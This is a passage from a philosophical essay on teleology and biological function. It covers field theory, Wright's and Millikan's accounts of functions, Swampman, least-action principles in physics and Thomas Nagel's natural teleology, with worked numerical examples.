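In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy", which biologists could use for the goal-directedness of living things without suggesting that evolution follows a plan or that Aristotle was right about final causes. Later writers defined it differently. Mayr applied it to processes that owe their goal-directedness to a program, such as a genetic program.

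Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, explain that Mayr used a separate word, "teleomatic", for processes such as a rock falling or a piece of iron cooling, which also reach an endpoint but simply follow the laws of nature. He thought a program had to set a teleonomic process going, and that negative feedback made the process more precise but was not essential to it.

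Nagel made two objections to Mayr's definition of goal-directed processes. The first is that we can't see an animal's program, so we must judge its goals in some other way. Okasha rightly answers that how we recognise a goal-directed process may differ from what makes it one. Nagel's second objection is that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but has no goal. This is harder for Mayr to answer, because the reflex meets his definition.

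### Guidance from a surrounding field

McShea and Babcock think the new word only hides the old problem. They try to explain how anything can be persistent and plastic. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, call persistence and plasticity hallmarks of goal-directed systems but do not offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions. They have noticed that, as a rule, a goal-directed thing sits inside a larger structure, or field, that guides it.

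The ship's sound makes both properties possible in a homing torpedo. If a current drags the torpedo off course, it can still steer by the sound, and a crew can release the torpedo from any point within the sound. The torpedo's electronics steer it but contain no information about where the ship is. Babcock and McShea contrast this "upper direction" with "lateral direction", as when one billiard ball strikes another of the same size and can't correct the second ball's path afterwards.

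Young sunflowers turn to follow the sun. The mechanism that bends the plant is internal, but sunflowers in a greenhouse with a fixed light stop turning from east to west. This is good evidence that the light, not a timetable in the plant, sets the direction.

The field can be much larger than a patch of sea. A dung beetle rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, so that other beetles are less likely to steal it. Bumps in the ground keep turning the beetle aside. The Milky Way holds a steady position in the night sky, and the beetle's nervous system uses it as a reference for correcting its course.

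A field can also lie inside an organism, as long as it is outside the things it guides. In a young fruit fly embryo, cells secrete molecules that form gradients along its length. The concentration at each point influences how the body divides into segments and where the head and limbs form. Genes help to make these molecules, but Babcock and McShea argue that genes are too small, and too deep inside single cells, to guide the whole. They compare development guided by genes alone to a fleet of self-driving cars with every turn programmed in advance for every possible trip, so that one early error would ruin everything after it.

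These examples make a strong case that outside structures often supply information that the guided thing lacks, but it is less clear that they supply the goal. The Milky Way doesn't determine that a beetle walks away from the dung pile, since the beetle could use the same stars to walk straight back to it.

Babcock and McShea consider a similar case, an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another because a gene has switched. They answer that there are probably two goal-directed systems, one in which light guides the movement and another in which some larger field in the body guides the switching of the gene. They may be right about the gene, but their answer implies that the state of the organism, rather than the light, determines whether it heads for the light or the dark.

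### Wanting as a field

McShea and Babcock believe that human wanting works in the same way. Like David Hume, they hold that thought never moves anyone to act without some desire or preference. A neighbour or a dog may interrupt a man on his way to post a letter, but his desire to post it persists and brings him back on course.

Babcock and McShea suggest that the desire is literally a field in the brain, perhaps a pattern of neural activity. It would be larger and longer-lasting than the mechanisms for thinking and movement that it surrounds, much as the ship's sound surrounds the torpedo. They find it somewhat encouraging that intentions change more slowly than thoughts, because the larger parts of nested systems usually change more slowly than the smaller ones. They admit that the proposal is speculative and has no support from neurobiology so far. They recommend it because it gives researchers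 something to look for in the brain, namely a nested structure.

Even if researchers find such a structure, they will have to explain why the desire is for the post office and not the bakery. An organism can reach food by following a gradient because the concentration rises toward the food. No such gradient connects the man's brain activity to the post office. That activity could keep bringing him back to this errand only if something in it were about the post office in particular, and the obvious candidate is a representation.

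### Whether field theory admits too much

McShea and Babcock accept that a ball rolling in a bowl is goal-directed, with gravity as its field. They also count a hurricane, which restores itself after disturbances while it remains over warm water. On their account, a mechanical watch isn't goal-directed because it doesn't correct itself when it runs slow, but a watch that takes the time from a phone is. García-Valdecasas objected in 2025 that the theory admits too much. The theory's definition of a field is open to this objection because almost any physical structure with smaller things inside it qualifies. Babcock and McShea's examples of fields include the wall of a balloon and the laws and customs involved in buying a pack of gum.

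McShea and Babcock reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees. The ball has one level of structure, a solid object in a gravitational field, while the beetle has fields within fields and many such systems running side by side for steering, smelling, growth and repair. They see an advantage in this view because it lets biologists ask how simple goal-directedness developed into the complex kind when life began. They challenge anyone who restricts goals to living things to explain why goals should have appeared exactly when life did.

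This reply explains why the ball seems so unlike the beetle, but not why the ball should have a goal. If persistence and plasticity are only hallmarks, something can have both and still lack a goal, as Nagel thought the marble did. Babcock and McShea (2023) also say that words like "aim" and "try" are apt because goal-directed things can fail, as most acorns do because squirrels eat them. A ball that sticks in a smear of honey halfway down the bowl doesn't reach the bottom either, but nothing has gone wrong for the ball as it has for the acorn, which dies.

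Field theory's torpedo is a good counterexample to premise 2, because it needn't represent the explosion that may follow. The theory is much less able to explain the cat at the empty mouse hole. A lingering smell might guide the cat, but if no mouse was ever there, the only field left is the supposed one in the cat's brain. That field would have to be directed at a mouse that doesn't exist, and McShea and Babcock themselves say that animal wanting seems to involve "explicit representations of the future". Until they can explain such wanting without representations, a defender of premise 2 can still apply it to the cat, though not to the torpedo.

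## Explanation by consequences and natural selection

Nagel thought explanations by goals add nothing to the facts about causes, but Charles Taylor thought they could be explanations in their own right. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), he proposed that behaviour has a goal when it occurs because the goal requires it.

### Taylor's teleological law

In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett restates Taylor's idea as a law about animals. Given an animal's build and situation at any moment, certain actions would soon lead to its eating. If eating is its goal, it reliably does such an action whenever it is physically able to. For example, it kills or climbs when doing so will lead to eating.

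Killing and climbing use different muscles, so someone who recorded only muscle movements would miss what they have in common. Taylor's law connects them by their shared result, though the animal's present situation causes it to act.

Taylor meant more by this than a reliable pattern. Turner, in *Cause, the Persistence of Teleology, and the Origins of the Philosophy*, quotes Taylor's contrast between a teleological law, which singles out a result that will come about unless something counteracts it, and Newton's principle of inertia, which doesn't single out any direction in which bodies naturally move. Taylor also held that behaviour is purposive only if teleological laws are basic. On his view, if someone could explain a fox's movements entirely by the workings of its nerves, the fox would not have been hunting. That seems too strict, since learning how the fox's nerves work gives us no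 reason to doubt that it was hunting.

The law also doesn't account well for goals that an animal can't reach or facts that it can't detect. A salmon may keep swimming toward a stream that has dried up, but the law doesn't predict this, because swimming on won't get the salmon there. If a rabbit lies under deep snow and gives off no scent, the law predicts that a fox will dig, because digging would lead to a meal, but the fox walks past. We could instead say that a fox does whatever it *registers* as leading to food, but then the fox needs an inner state that links the action to the result, and a defender of premise 2 will call that state a representation.

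### Wright's two formulas

Larry Wright kept Taylor's "because" but loosened the link between behaviour and goal, and he didn't ask for basic laws. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), he gives this formula for goals:

$$S \text{ does } B \text{ for the sake of } G \iff \begin{cases} B \text{ tends to bring about } G, \text{ and} \\ B \text{ occurs because it tends to bring about } G. \end{cases}$$

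He had already given a similar formula for functions in a 1973 article:

$$\text{The function of } X \text{ is } Z \iff \begin{cases} Z \text{ is a consequence of } X\text{'s being there, and} \\ X \text{ is there because it does } Z. \end{cases}$$

Wright's formula separates a function from a useful side effect. Circulating blood is a function of the heart because it is a result of having a heart and also explains why animals have hearts. The heart also makes a thumping sound that is useful to doctors, but the sound is not a function because it doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

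The word "tends" lets Wright's account cover goals that are never reached. A salmon may never get home, and a cat may wait at an empty mouse hole. Wright can still say that the salmon swims upstream because doing so tends to bring salmon home, and that the cat waits because waiting at mouse holes tends to catch mice.

The woman's evening walk fits the formula for goals if walking tends to improve health and she walks because it does. But a man might wear a copper bracelet to cure his arthritis. Copper bracelets don't tend to cure arthritis, so by Wright's formula he isn't wearing it for that purpose, although he plainly is. His belief that the bracelet works explains his behaviour. The same seems true of the woman, who would still be walking for her health if doctors had been wrong about walking. A defender of Wright can answer that people came to believe in walking because of its real effects,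 but this reply doesn't apply to the bracelet.

### The leaking hose and the stick

The philosopher Christopher Boorse attacked Wright's formula for functions in 1976. In one of his examples, a scientist builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine gas. After switching it on, he notices a leak in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The gas escapes because of the leak, and the leak remains because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it. By Wright's formula, the leak has the function of releasing gas.

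In a similar case that involves no people, a stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock, and the eddy it creates holds it there. The stick stays against the rock because it causes the eddy, but nobody thinks that making eddies is the stick's purpose. Koons gives two more examples in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*. Ice keeps a crack in a rock open, and the ice is there because the crack is open. Fast water keeps a channel free of silt, and it flows fast because there is no silt.

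Wright could reply that "X is there" should mean that X came to be there, not just that it stayed. The escaping gas explains why nobody mended the leak, but not why the hose split. However, this reading would exclude some real functions. If a tree falls across a stream and a farmer leaves it there as a bridge, the tree has the function of a bridge, even though its usefulness explains only why it stayed.

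### An effect that is good for something

Mark Bedau thought that value is missing from examples like the stick. The eddy does the stick no good, and the leak harms the scientist. Koons reports a thought experiment by Alvin Plantinga that suggests the same thing. A Nazi-like regime introduces a mutation into a minority it hates. The mutation makes people almost blind and makes seeing painful, and the regime kills everyone in the minority who lacks it. The mutation becomes common because it damages sight, but it would be odd to say that damaging sight is its function.

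According to Koons, Bedau distinguished three ways value might enter into teleological explanation. The weakest requires only that a thing has a good effect, which would make holding up spectacles a function of the nose. A stronger version takes Wright's formula and adds that the effect must be good. The strongest requires that the thing is there partly *because* its effect is good.

To see why the strongest version might be necessary, suppose a minnow shelters in the stick's eddy. The stick is there because it makes the eddy, and the eddy is good for the minnow, so simply adding goodness to Wright's formula would still give the stick a function. The strongest version excludes this case because the minnow's safety has nothing to do with why the stick stays where it is.

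Bedau thinks biology never uses this strongest version, because goodness has no place among causes in modern science. Koons replies that goodness can have a place there if we define an organism's good by how its functions fit together. He starts with effects that satisfy Wright's formula, which contains no value terms. In an organism, most of these effects support one another, as when the lungs supply oxygen to the heart and the heart pumps it to the lungs' tissues. Koons also requires that this mutual support help explain why organisms of that kind exist. An organism's good then consists in its main functions succeeding. The stick has only one such effect, its eddy, so nothing is good or bad for it.

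Bedau's repair relies on what is "good for" a thing, which seems to require a subject with interests, and so perhaps an agent. That subject need not have a mind, since water is good for a fern that wants nothing. Oil is also good for an engine, but only because somebody wants the engine to run. If the fern's case is different, the fern must have its own standard for doing well or badly, which is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues require of a minimal agent.

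Value and selection can also conflict. Koons mentions genes that cause themselves to be copied many times on a chromosome even though they harm the organism. The genes are there because they cause this copying, so by Wright's formula the copying is their function. Someone who thinks a function must benefit the organism has to deny this. One could still call the copying a function by saying it is good for the gene, but then "good for" would mean little more than "helps to spread".

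### What Darwin changed

In *Natural Theology* (1802), William Paley argued that living things have their structures because a benevolent creator designed those structures for certain purposes. On this view, animals have eyes because eyes let them see, and the explanation works because the creator foresaw what eyes would do.

Darwin's theory also explains eyes by what they do. Animals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variations help animals survive and breed. If animals that see slightly better leave more offspring, better eyes become common, and after many such steps the result can look designed. Animals have eyes today because seeing helped their ancestors survive and breed, and nobody had to foresee that benefit.

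Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether Darwin's theory of natural selection removed teleology from biology. In a preface to Darwin's book on orchids, the biologist Michael Ghiselin credits him with "getting rid of teleology". In a 1993 article, *Darwin was a Teleologist*, James Lennox points out that Darwin used the term "final causes" in his notebooks on species and for the rest of his life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwin's contemporaries already disagreed about whether he had removed teleological explanation or revived it.

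Darwin's wording doesn't settle whether his theory is teleological, since he might have kept an old phrase out of habit. If teleology means that a purpose in some mind shaped the eye, Ghiselin is right that Darwin's theory does without it. But if it means explaining a thing by what it is good for, as Wright's formula suggests, Darwin's theory provides such explanations and shows how they can be true. Lennox seems right about this wider sense, which is also the one that matters for whether teleology needs an agent.

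It is less clear how much the theory explains. Elliott Sober compares selection to a rule that admits children to a classroom only if they can read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why any particular child can. In the same way, selection might explain why all tigers have claws without explaining why a particular tiger has them. Karen Neander answered that selection does more than filter, because the spread of one useful variation changes which variations are likely to arise next. An eye with many coordinated parts can therefore develop gradually, even though it would almost never have appeared in a single step. Her reply is strong for complex organs but weaker for a simple trait that arose from one mutation.

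### Functions as selected effects

Ruth Millikan and Neander used Darwin's explanation to define function. On their view, a trait's function is what earlier traits of its kind did that caused them to be reproduced. A trait's *selected effect* is the effect for which natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it.

Millikan changed Wright's "because" to make this explicit. She thought that what a heart does now can't explain why it is there, so its presence must depend on what past hearts did. Wright rejected this change. Koons defends him by saying that hearts' tendency to pump blood is a timeless fact about how the world works, and that such facts can help explain events. But that tendency made no difference to any animal until there were hearts that pumped. Koons may be right that the general fact explains something, but in the cases biologists study it does so through a history like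 the one Millikan describes.

This explanation, like the explanation of the tiger's claws that Kreines finds in Hegel, doesn't need anything to represent a future result, so it too counts against premise 2 of the argument for an agent. It works even when the result is rare. Nearly all sperm die without reaching an egg, but each has a tail because the tails of earlier sperm carried a few of them to eggs.

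The definition also excludes the stick and the leaking hose, which don't descend from earlier sticks and leaks. *Functions* (Godfrey-Smith, 1993) gives a similar example of a small rock that stays in a stream because it is holding up a larger one, and Millikan's requirement of reproduction excludes that too. And the definition explains how a part can fail at its function. A diseased heart still comes from a line of hearts that spread by pumping, so pumping remains its function. The philosopher Paul Davies objects that if hearts are by definition things that pump, then something that can't pump isn't a heart and can't be a bad one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers that we can identify hearts partly by their structure.

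Selection theorists disagree about whether a trait must have outcompeted alternatives to have a function. Buller, in *Etiological theories*, distinguishes a strong version of the theory, in which selection must have favoured the trait for its effect, from a weak one, in which ancestors with the trait only had to benefit from it and pass it on. Suppose that every animal in a population has always had the same useful enzyme. The enzyme has a function under the weak version but not the strong one, because selection never favoured it over an alternative.

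A trait's use can change too. Feathers may have spread first because they attracted mates, then because they kept animals warm, and only later because they helped them fly. Some fish in dark caves still have eyes but can no longer see with them. Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that functions depend on recent selection. By this standard, flight is now a function of many birds' feathers, and seeing is no longer a function of the cave fish's eyes. Critics complain that "recent" is vague, but a trait may lose its function gradually.

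Abilities that arise within a lifetime are harder for the theory to explain. A person's immune system can make antibodies to a disease that none of her ancestors met, and her brain can learn to recognise telephones. Justin Garson extended the theory to such cases in 2017 by including *differential retention*, in which some items in a population last longer than others because of what they do. When a brain strengthens one connection between nerve cells and loses a competing one, the connection that lasts can have a function, even though it leaves no offspring. The theory could also apply to a machine whose training keeps some settings and discards others.

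But hard pebbles on a beach also outlast soft ones, and their hardness isn't for anything. Garson requires the items to belong to a population, so that how one fares affects how the others fare. Competing nerve connections meet this condition better than pebbles do, since what happens to one pebble usually doesn't affect how long its neighbours last.

Even reproduction may not be enough for something to have a function. Bedau imagines a lifeless world in which crystals undergo natural selection because some kinds make more copies of themselves than others. Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, agrees with Bedau that nothing in that world has a function. A selection theorist could accept that the crystals have functions, or could say that only parts of living things have them. The second answer fits ordinary judgement better, but it implies that something besides selection matters.

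### Harvey and the heart

William Harvey said in the seventeenth century that the heart's function was to pump blood. He knew nothing about natural selection, so critics conclude that "function" can't mean "selected effect".

Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, answers that she is saying what functions are, as a chemist might say what water is, rather than analysing what people mean by the word "function". People recognised water long before anyone knew about hydrogen, and Harvey could likewise recognise a function without knowing what made it one. Neander instead analyses the concept that present-day biologists use, which need not match Harvey's.

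Both replies explain how Harvey could be right about the heart, but Millikan's comparison also leaves her theory open to counterexamples. Chemists showed that water is H₂O by analysing samples that everyone agreed were water. Clear cases of functions without selection would count against Millikan's theory, just as samples of water without hydrogen would count against the chemists' conclusion.

### A creature made by chance

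Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, the tree's particles form an exact physical copy of him. He was interested in whether this "Swampman" would have thoughts, but philosophers of biology ask whether its organs would have functions. Swampman's heart keeps him alive as Davidson's did. But Swampman has no ancestors, so according to the selected-effect theory his heart isn't for pumping blood, and it would not be malfunctioning if it stopped.

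Millikan accepts this result. Selection theorists often add that they are explaining real organisms and needn't worry about science fiction. Nguyen responds with a case he expects to happen. Several groups of biologists are trying to build a simple living cell from non-living molecules. It would need a container, a metabolism, and a program that stores information and controls the rest. Nguyen calls the first such cell Eve. He argues that the part that runs Eve's metabolism would have the function of running it, even though Eve would have no parents and no history of selection.

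Nguyen uses a further case to answer the objection that the part gets its function from the biologists, as a watch gets its function from a watchmaker. A biologist named Alice, who has built hundreds of such cells, hits her head and comes to believe the metabolic part stores information and the informational part runs the metabolism. She then builds an exact copy of Eve, called Steve. Alice doesn't intend Steve's metabolic part to run his metabolism, but it keeps him alive the same way Eve's does. Nguyen concludes that this part has a biological function that doesn't come from anyone's intentions.

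A selection theorist can say that we attribute a function to Steve's part only because it resembles parts of organisms that do have an evolutionary history. If Steve divides and his descendants spread, their metabolic parts will acquire functions in the ordinary way. But it's hard to believe that the part has no function in Steve but has one in his great-grandchildren, when it does the same work in all of them. Koons adds that every new adaptation starts out without such a history. On Millikan's theory, the first useful version of a trait has no function, however much it helps the animal.

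The selected-effect theory can still be defended against these examples if it is limited to functions that explain why a trait is common. But the examples make it much harder to accept as an account of everything a part can be for.

### When selection is complicated

Joshua Christie and colleagues argue in a 2022 article that selected effects often don't explain traits, even in real populations. A trait's effect on reproduction can depend on how common the trait is, and traits can change the surroundings that affect them.

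Warning colours illustrate the problem. Suppose that some members of a harmless species of butterfly look like a poisonous species, so birds avoid them. The more common these mimics are, the more often birds discover that the colours mean nothing. Let $p$ be the proportion of the species with warning colours, and suppose that their net advantage over plain butterflies is

$$A(p) = 0.3(1-p) - 0.1$$

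where the first term is the protection and the second is the cost of growing the colours. The advantage is large when mimics are rare and disappears when $p$ reaches two-thirds. From then on, mimics and plain butterflies do equally well. The colours are no longer spreading because they protect, and their frequency depends on the cost as much as the protection. Christie and colleagues think that such cases are common enough to make the simple ones uninteresting.

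Samir Okasha replied that the difficulty is less serious if populations usually settle at a stable equilibrium. The butterfly population does settle at one. If $p$ falls to a half, mimics have an advantage of 0.05 and become more common again, so the protection still helps to explain why the colours haven't disappeared. Garson replied that Christie and colleagues had chosen the wrong thing to explain. He says that philosophers have asked for two thousand years what traits are for, and that answering this question often means citing a recent or partial contribution to fitness, even when the full history is more complicated.

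These replies work for the butterflies because we can separate the colours' benefits from their harms. They would work less well for a population that never stabilises, in which an effect that helps a trait spread in one generation hinders it a few generations later. In such a population, a biologist may be able to describe how the trait's frequency changes but have no good answer to what the trait is for.

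### Cummins on what parts do

In *Functional analysis*, Cummins thought that a part's function explains how a larger system can do something. He rejected the assumption that it must explain why the part is there. For example, single-celled organisms called protozoans have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that pumps out excess water. This function explains how the organism gets rid of water, but not where the vacuole came from. Cummins attributed the vacuole to the organism's genes, and thought that selection only removes organisms whose genes serve them badly.

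*Functional Analysis and Etiology* replies that functions can also help to explain why structures are present, even in organisms that evolved. The two kinds of explanation don't have to compete. Garson distinguishes asking why something is there from asking what it does, and a biologist can ask both questions about the same vacuole. Palaeontologists may have to rely on the second, because they often can't find out what selection favoured in an extinct animal.

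Under Cummins's analysis, Swampman's heart has a function immediately, because it helps explain how his blood circulates. But the analysis also gives functions to far too many things. As Tugby points out, mist helps produce rainbows and some genes help produce cancer, but biologists don't say that those genes are for producing cancer. Cummins himself noticed that the heart also causes the circulatory system to make noise. He answered that a part has a function only relative to the capacity an investigator is trying to explain. A doctor explaining how blood reaches the brain will mention the heart's pumping, not its noise.

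This makes functions depend on an agent who chooses which of the heart's effects to study, even though no mind has to design the heart. Bigelow and Pargetter object in *Functions* that hearts would have had the same functions if no one had ever taken an interest in them. Cummins can allow that hearts would still have pumped, but he can't say that pumping, rather than making noise, was their function without referring to somebody's interests. He also gives up the idea of malfunction, so a heart with a hole in it merely lacks a capacity that other hearts have.

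### From functions to goals

Even if selection explains what every part of an organism is for, it doesn't show that the whole organism pursues any goal. For example, selection explains why oysters have protective shells, but that doesn't show that protection is the oyster's goal.

A selection theorist could apply Wright's formula for goals to behaviour. A bacterium swims towards food because doing so fed its ancestors, so feeding is what the swimming is for. But the knee-jerk reflex, Nagel's example of a response without a goal, also has a history of selection, so to find the bacterium's goal we have to look at how it corrects its course as well as at its ancestors. Human beings can also pursue goals through behaviour that was never selected for, such as starving themselves in a hunger strike.

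Tugby argues that functions depend on goals, and not the other way round. He thinks selection theories are too narrow, because parts can have functions for which selection never favoured them. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, for example, and digging seems to be a function of the flippers whether or not it influenced their evolution. Cummins's theory, on the other hand, is too broad. Tugby's remedy is to count an effect as a function only if it contributes to a goal of the system. He takes the formula from Boorse:

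$$X \text{ performs function } Z \text{ at } t \iff \begin{cases} X \text{ is doing } Z \text{ at } t, \text{ and} \\ \text{this contributes causally to a goal } G \text{ of system } S. \end{cases}$$

A soldier's notebook that stops a bullet performs a function at that moment, because it contributes to his goal of staying alive. It doesn't *have* the function of stopping bullets, since notebooks rarely do so. Hearts have the function of pumping because they typically help organisms survive by pumping. A gene that causes cancer doesn't have the function of causing it, because cancer works against survival. The formula also allows for selected functions, since selection would have favoured effects that contributed to survival and reproduction in the past.

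This account has trouble with widespread malfunction. If an epidemic stopped most hearts, pumping would no longer be typical, but those hearts would still be defective. Boorse answers that we should judge what is typical over a longer period. But he then has to rely on the past to say what a present heart is for, much as Millikan does, and he can't say exactly how much of the past to include. He also accepts that if most people wore spectacles, holding them up would become a normal function of the nose, which many people would take as a reason to reject the theory.

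Tugby's argument also depends on what it means for an organism to have survival as a goal. *Rethinking Biological Functions* defends a similar account and points out that organisms spend energy and resources in pursuit of their goals. That fits a bacterium climbing a gradient, but an oyster also spends energy growing its shell. Bigelow and Pargetter call their theory a cousin of goal theories, but they hold that a part has a function if it is disposed to help the organism survive, whether or not the organism is directed towards survival. Tugby says we can restate such theories in terms of goals. But the restatement makes functions depend on goals only if survival is a goal of the organism, and not just a result that its parts help bring about.

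## Ends built into laws and powers

If functions depend on goals, as Tugby argues, we still need to know what goals depend on. Some philosophers and physicists have thought that laws of nature, or the basic properties of things, are directed at ends. If so, directedness requires neither an agent nor an organism, and even a ray of light could be directed at an end.

### The quickest path into water

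In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that light travels between two points along the path that takes the least time. In *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, Glick borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of light to a lifeguard, who runs along the beach before entering the sea because she runs faster than she swims.

Suppose a lamp hangs 3 metres above a pool, and a coin lies 4 metres below the surface and 7 metres to one side. Light travels about 0.3 metres per nanosecond in air and 0.225 in water. If it enters the water $x$ metres along from the point under the lamp, the trip takes, in nanoseconds,

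$$t(x) = \frac{\sqrt{3^2+x^2}}{0.3} + \frac{\sqrt{4^2+(7-x)^2}}{0.225}$$

The straight line enters at 3 metres and takes 39.28 nanoseconds. The path that enters at 4 metres is the quickest, at 38.89 nanoseconds, and the one that enters at 5 metres takes 39.31.

The ordinary law of refraction, Snell's law, doesn't mention time. It says that the sines of the two angles that the ray makes with a line perpendicular to the surface have a fixed ratio. For air and water, the ratio is $0.3/0.225 = 4/3$. A ray that enters at 4 metres makes an angle in air with a sine of 4/5 and an angle in water with a sine of 3/5, so the ratio is indeed 4/3. The two laws always agree, because the time is least where

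$$\frac{dt}{dx} = \frac{\sin\alpha}{v_1} - \frac{\sin\beta}{v_2} = 0$$

and this is Snell's law rearranged.

Leibniz preferred Fermat's explanation to Descartes's mechanical one. He suspected that Descartes would never have found the law of refraction by mechanical reasoning if he hadn't heard of Snell's discovery in Holland. Fermat's principle seems to require foresight, since the best place for light to enter the water depends on where the coin is. Feynman asked how the light finds out which path is quickest, and whether it smells the nearby paths. Anyone who thinks that light can't do this may conclude that a mind arranged its path.

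But the light isn't trying to reach the coin. The lamp shines in all directions, and rays that enter the water at other points end up in other places. We picked the coin and then asked which ray gets there, so the end of the path is, as Glick points out, one of the premises of the explanation.

The wave theory of light also explains the path without attributing foresight to light. Christiaan Huygens proposed in 1678 that every point a light wave reaches becomes the source of a new wave. Moving the entry point a millimetre from the 4-metre mark changes the travel time by less than half a femtosecond (a femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond). Visible light completes a cycle in about 2 femtoseconds, so waves entering near this mark reach the coin almost in step and strengthen one another. At the 3-metre mark, the same shift changes the time by nearly 800 femtoseconds, or about 400 cycles,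 so waves from neighbouring points arrive out of step and cancel.

### What nature was supposed to save

Pierre Maupertuis thought Fermat was wrong that light minimises travel time. Like Newton, he believed that light consists of particles that move faster in denser materials, which would mean that light doesn't take the quickest path into water. In 1744 he proposed that nature instead minimises *action*, which for a particle of mass $m$ and speed $v$ is $\int mv\,ds$, its momentum added up along its path. In *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, Veldman (2023) quotes him calling this quantity "the true expense of Nature". Maupertuis believed that the Creator had made nature economical. He wanted a final cause to take the place of forces and, according to Meer (2022), defended this as a new kind of teleology.

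If light moved 4/3 times as fast in water as in air, Maupertuis's principle would give the same path in the pool as Fermat's, entering the water at 4 metres. Light is slower in water, so Maupertuis had the right path but was wrong about which quantity it minimises. We can't infer from the path alone what nature is economising on, or whether it is economising at all.

Light sometimes takes the longest path. In the 1750s, Jean d'Alembert and Patrick d'Arcy raised the case of a concave mirror. Suppose a mirror is a half-circle with a radius of 1 metre, with a lamp at one end and an eye at the other. Light that reaches the eye after one bounce hits the middle of the mirror and travels 2.83 metres. If it bounced 30 degrees further round, it would travel only 2.73 metres. Its speed is the same throughout, so the actual path has the greatest time and action of any single-bounce path.

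Physicists therefore say only that the action is *stationary*, meaning that a very small change of path barely changes it. This is true at both a maximum and a minimum, and in both cases waves from neighbouring paths stay in step. The mirror is also a counterexample to Glick's view that least time, unlike least action, picks out a best path.

Veldman argues that the mirror wasn't enough to refute Maupertuis, who could have said that nature prefers a minimum wherever there is one. But Maupertuis also needed action to be something that nature uses up, and a single principle for all of physics, and he had neither. Leonhard Euler, who supported him, showed that the same integral can be written as $\int mv^2\,dt$, which adds up over time a quantity that Leibniz thought nature conserves. D'Arcy could then ask whether nature was using as little of this quantity as possible or conserving it. Maupertuis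 also had to use different formulas for light, collisions and levers.

The modern principle defines action as kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over time:

$$S = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} (T - V)\,dt, \qquad \delta S = 0$$

The principle gives a parabola as the path of a ball thrown from one place to another. Newton's laws give the same parabola moment by moment, from only the ball's present motion and the force on it. Joseph-Louis Lagrange concluded that the principle was a result of the laws of mechanics and had no deeper meaning.

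The equivalence doesn't prove that Lagrange was right, because it holds in both directions. Glick suggests that the principle may constrain what the laws of motion can be, which would explain why a version of it survived when Einstein replaced Newton's laws. But a constraint need not be a goal. The conservation of energy also limits what a system can do over its whole history, and physicists don't usually think of it as the system's goal.

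### What a teleological law would look like

In a 2006 essay, John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan asked what teleological causation would be if it existed. Their example is a rock that seeks the centre of the Earth. Under their law, as stated in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj 2023), the rock always takes the available path that brings it toward the centre fastest over the next short while. It therefore falls into a bucket beneath it, even if going around the bucket would eventually take it further down. The law determines the rock's motion by what brings it nearer to its end, and the rock doesn't need to know or want anything.

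Kodaj doubts that this captures goals in general. He imagines a stone that jumps most of the way to the Moon every five seconds and obeys Hawthorne and Nolan's law between jumps. Under that law, the stone's end between jumps is the centre of the Earth, but it is plainly on its way to the Moon. Fast approach is also a poor guide to ends that aren't places, since a foetus may be developing into a healthy baby without doing so as fast as it possibly could.

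We couldn't tell by watching rocks fall to the ground whether they obey Hawthorne and Nolan's law or ordinary gravity, since both send them straight down. The difference shows up in orbit, where, as Kodaj notes, a stone released at the International Space Station keeps circling the Earth and so doesn't obey Hawthorne and Nolan's law. A defender could say that the stone's sideways motion limits which paths are open to it, but each such limit makes the law more like ordinary mechanics.

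Better evidence would come from changing what leads to the end while keeping everything that acts on the rock the same. Suppose a rock rolls down to a fork between two identical channels, one of which is blocked much further along. Ordinary laws predict that the rock will enter each channel equally often. If it usually entered the open one, and switched when someone moved the block, that would be evidence of a law that depends on the end, provided that no signal could reach the rock from the block. This law would have to depend on things further ahead than Hawthorne and Nolan's law does, which sends the rock into the bucket. An ordinary force between rocks and blocks might also explain the result, but that would become hard to believe if trapdoors, magnets and sharp bends had the same effect and had nothing in common except that they stopped the rock from getting down.

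Kodaj's own definition of robust teleology has a similar requirement. A thing must reach its goal persistently and plastically, and its disposition to do so must not reduce to the properties of its parts or of anything else. A rat that finds food from anywhere in a maze easily meets the requirement of persistence and plasticity. But its disposition is reducible if its nerves and muscles fully explain how it finds the food, as most scientists expect they do.

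Nobody has found a rock that passes the test at the fork. But if such a rock is possible, premise 2 of the argument for an agent isn't true by definition. Under this law, a present fact (which channel is open) would affect the rock without anything representing that fact. Defenders of premise 2 must therefore argue that our world has no such laws.

### Thomas Nagel's natural teleology

Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel) suggested in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) that our world may have laws of this kind. He thinks that consciousness, reasoning and value can't be reduced to physics, and that they are too important to be accidental side effects of it. He also wants to explain them without a God who intervenes. He suggests instead that nature has a built-in tendency to produce living and conscious beings.

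Nagel's proposal requires the laws of physics to leave more than one future possible. Some of these futures are steps on the way to life, and he proposes that they are more probable than physics alone implies, "simply because they are on the path toward a certain outcome". For example, suppose physics gives a chemical reaction a chance of 1 in 1,000, and a teleological law doubles this because the product is a step towards life. In 100,000 trials, chemists would then see about 200 reactions instead of about 100, a difference far too large to be luck. They would also have to show that the reaction's connection with life mattered, perhaps by finding the same excess in quite different reactions that also lead to life. Nagel bases his case on what he thinks a satisfactory explanation of the mind would require, not on experimental results like these.

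Yates (2013), in a review also titled *Mind and Cosmos*, finds two different requirements in Nagel's book. One is that an explanation should make what it explains probable. Yates replies that smoking can explain why someone died of lung cancer, even though most heavy smokers don't die of it. If Nagel were right that science needs explanations that make things probable, and the laws of physics leave things to chance, we would need teleological laws to explain even something as ordinary as a pleasant afternoon.

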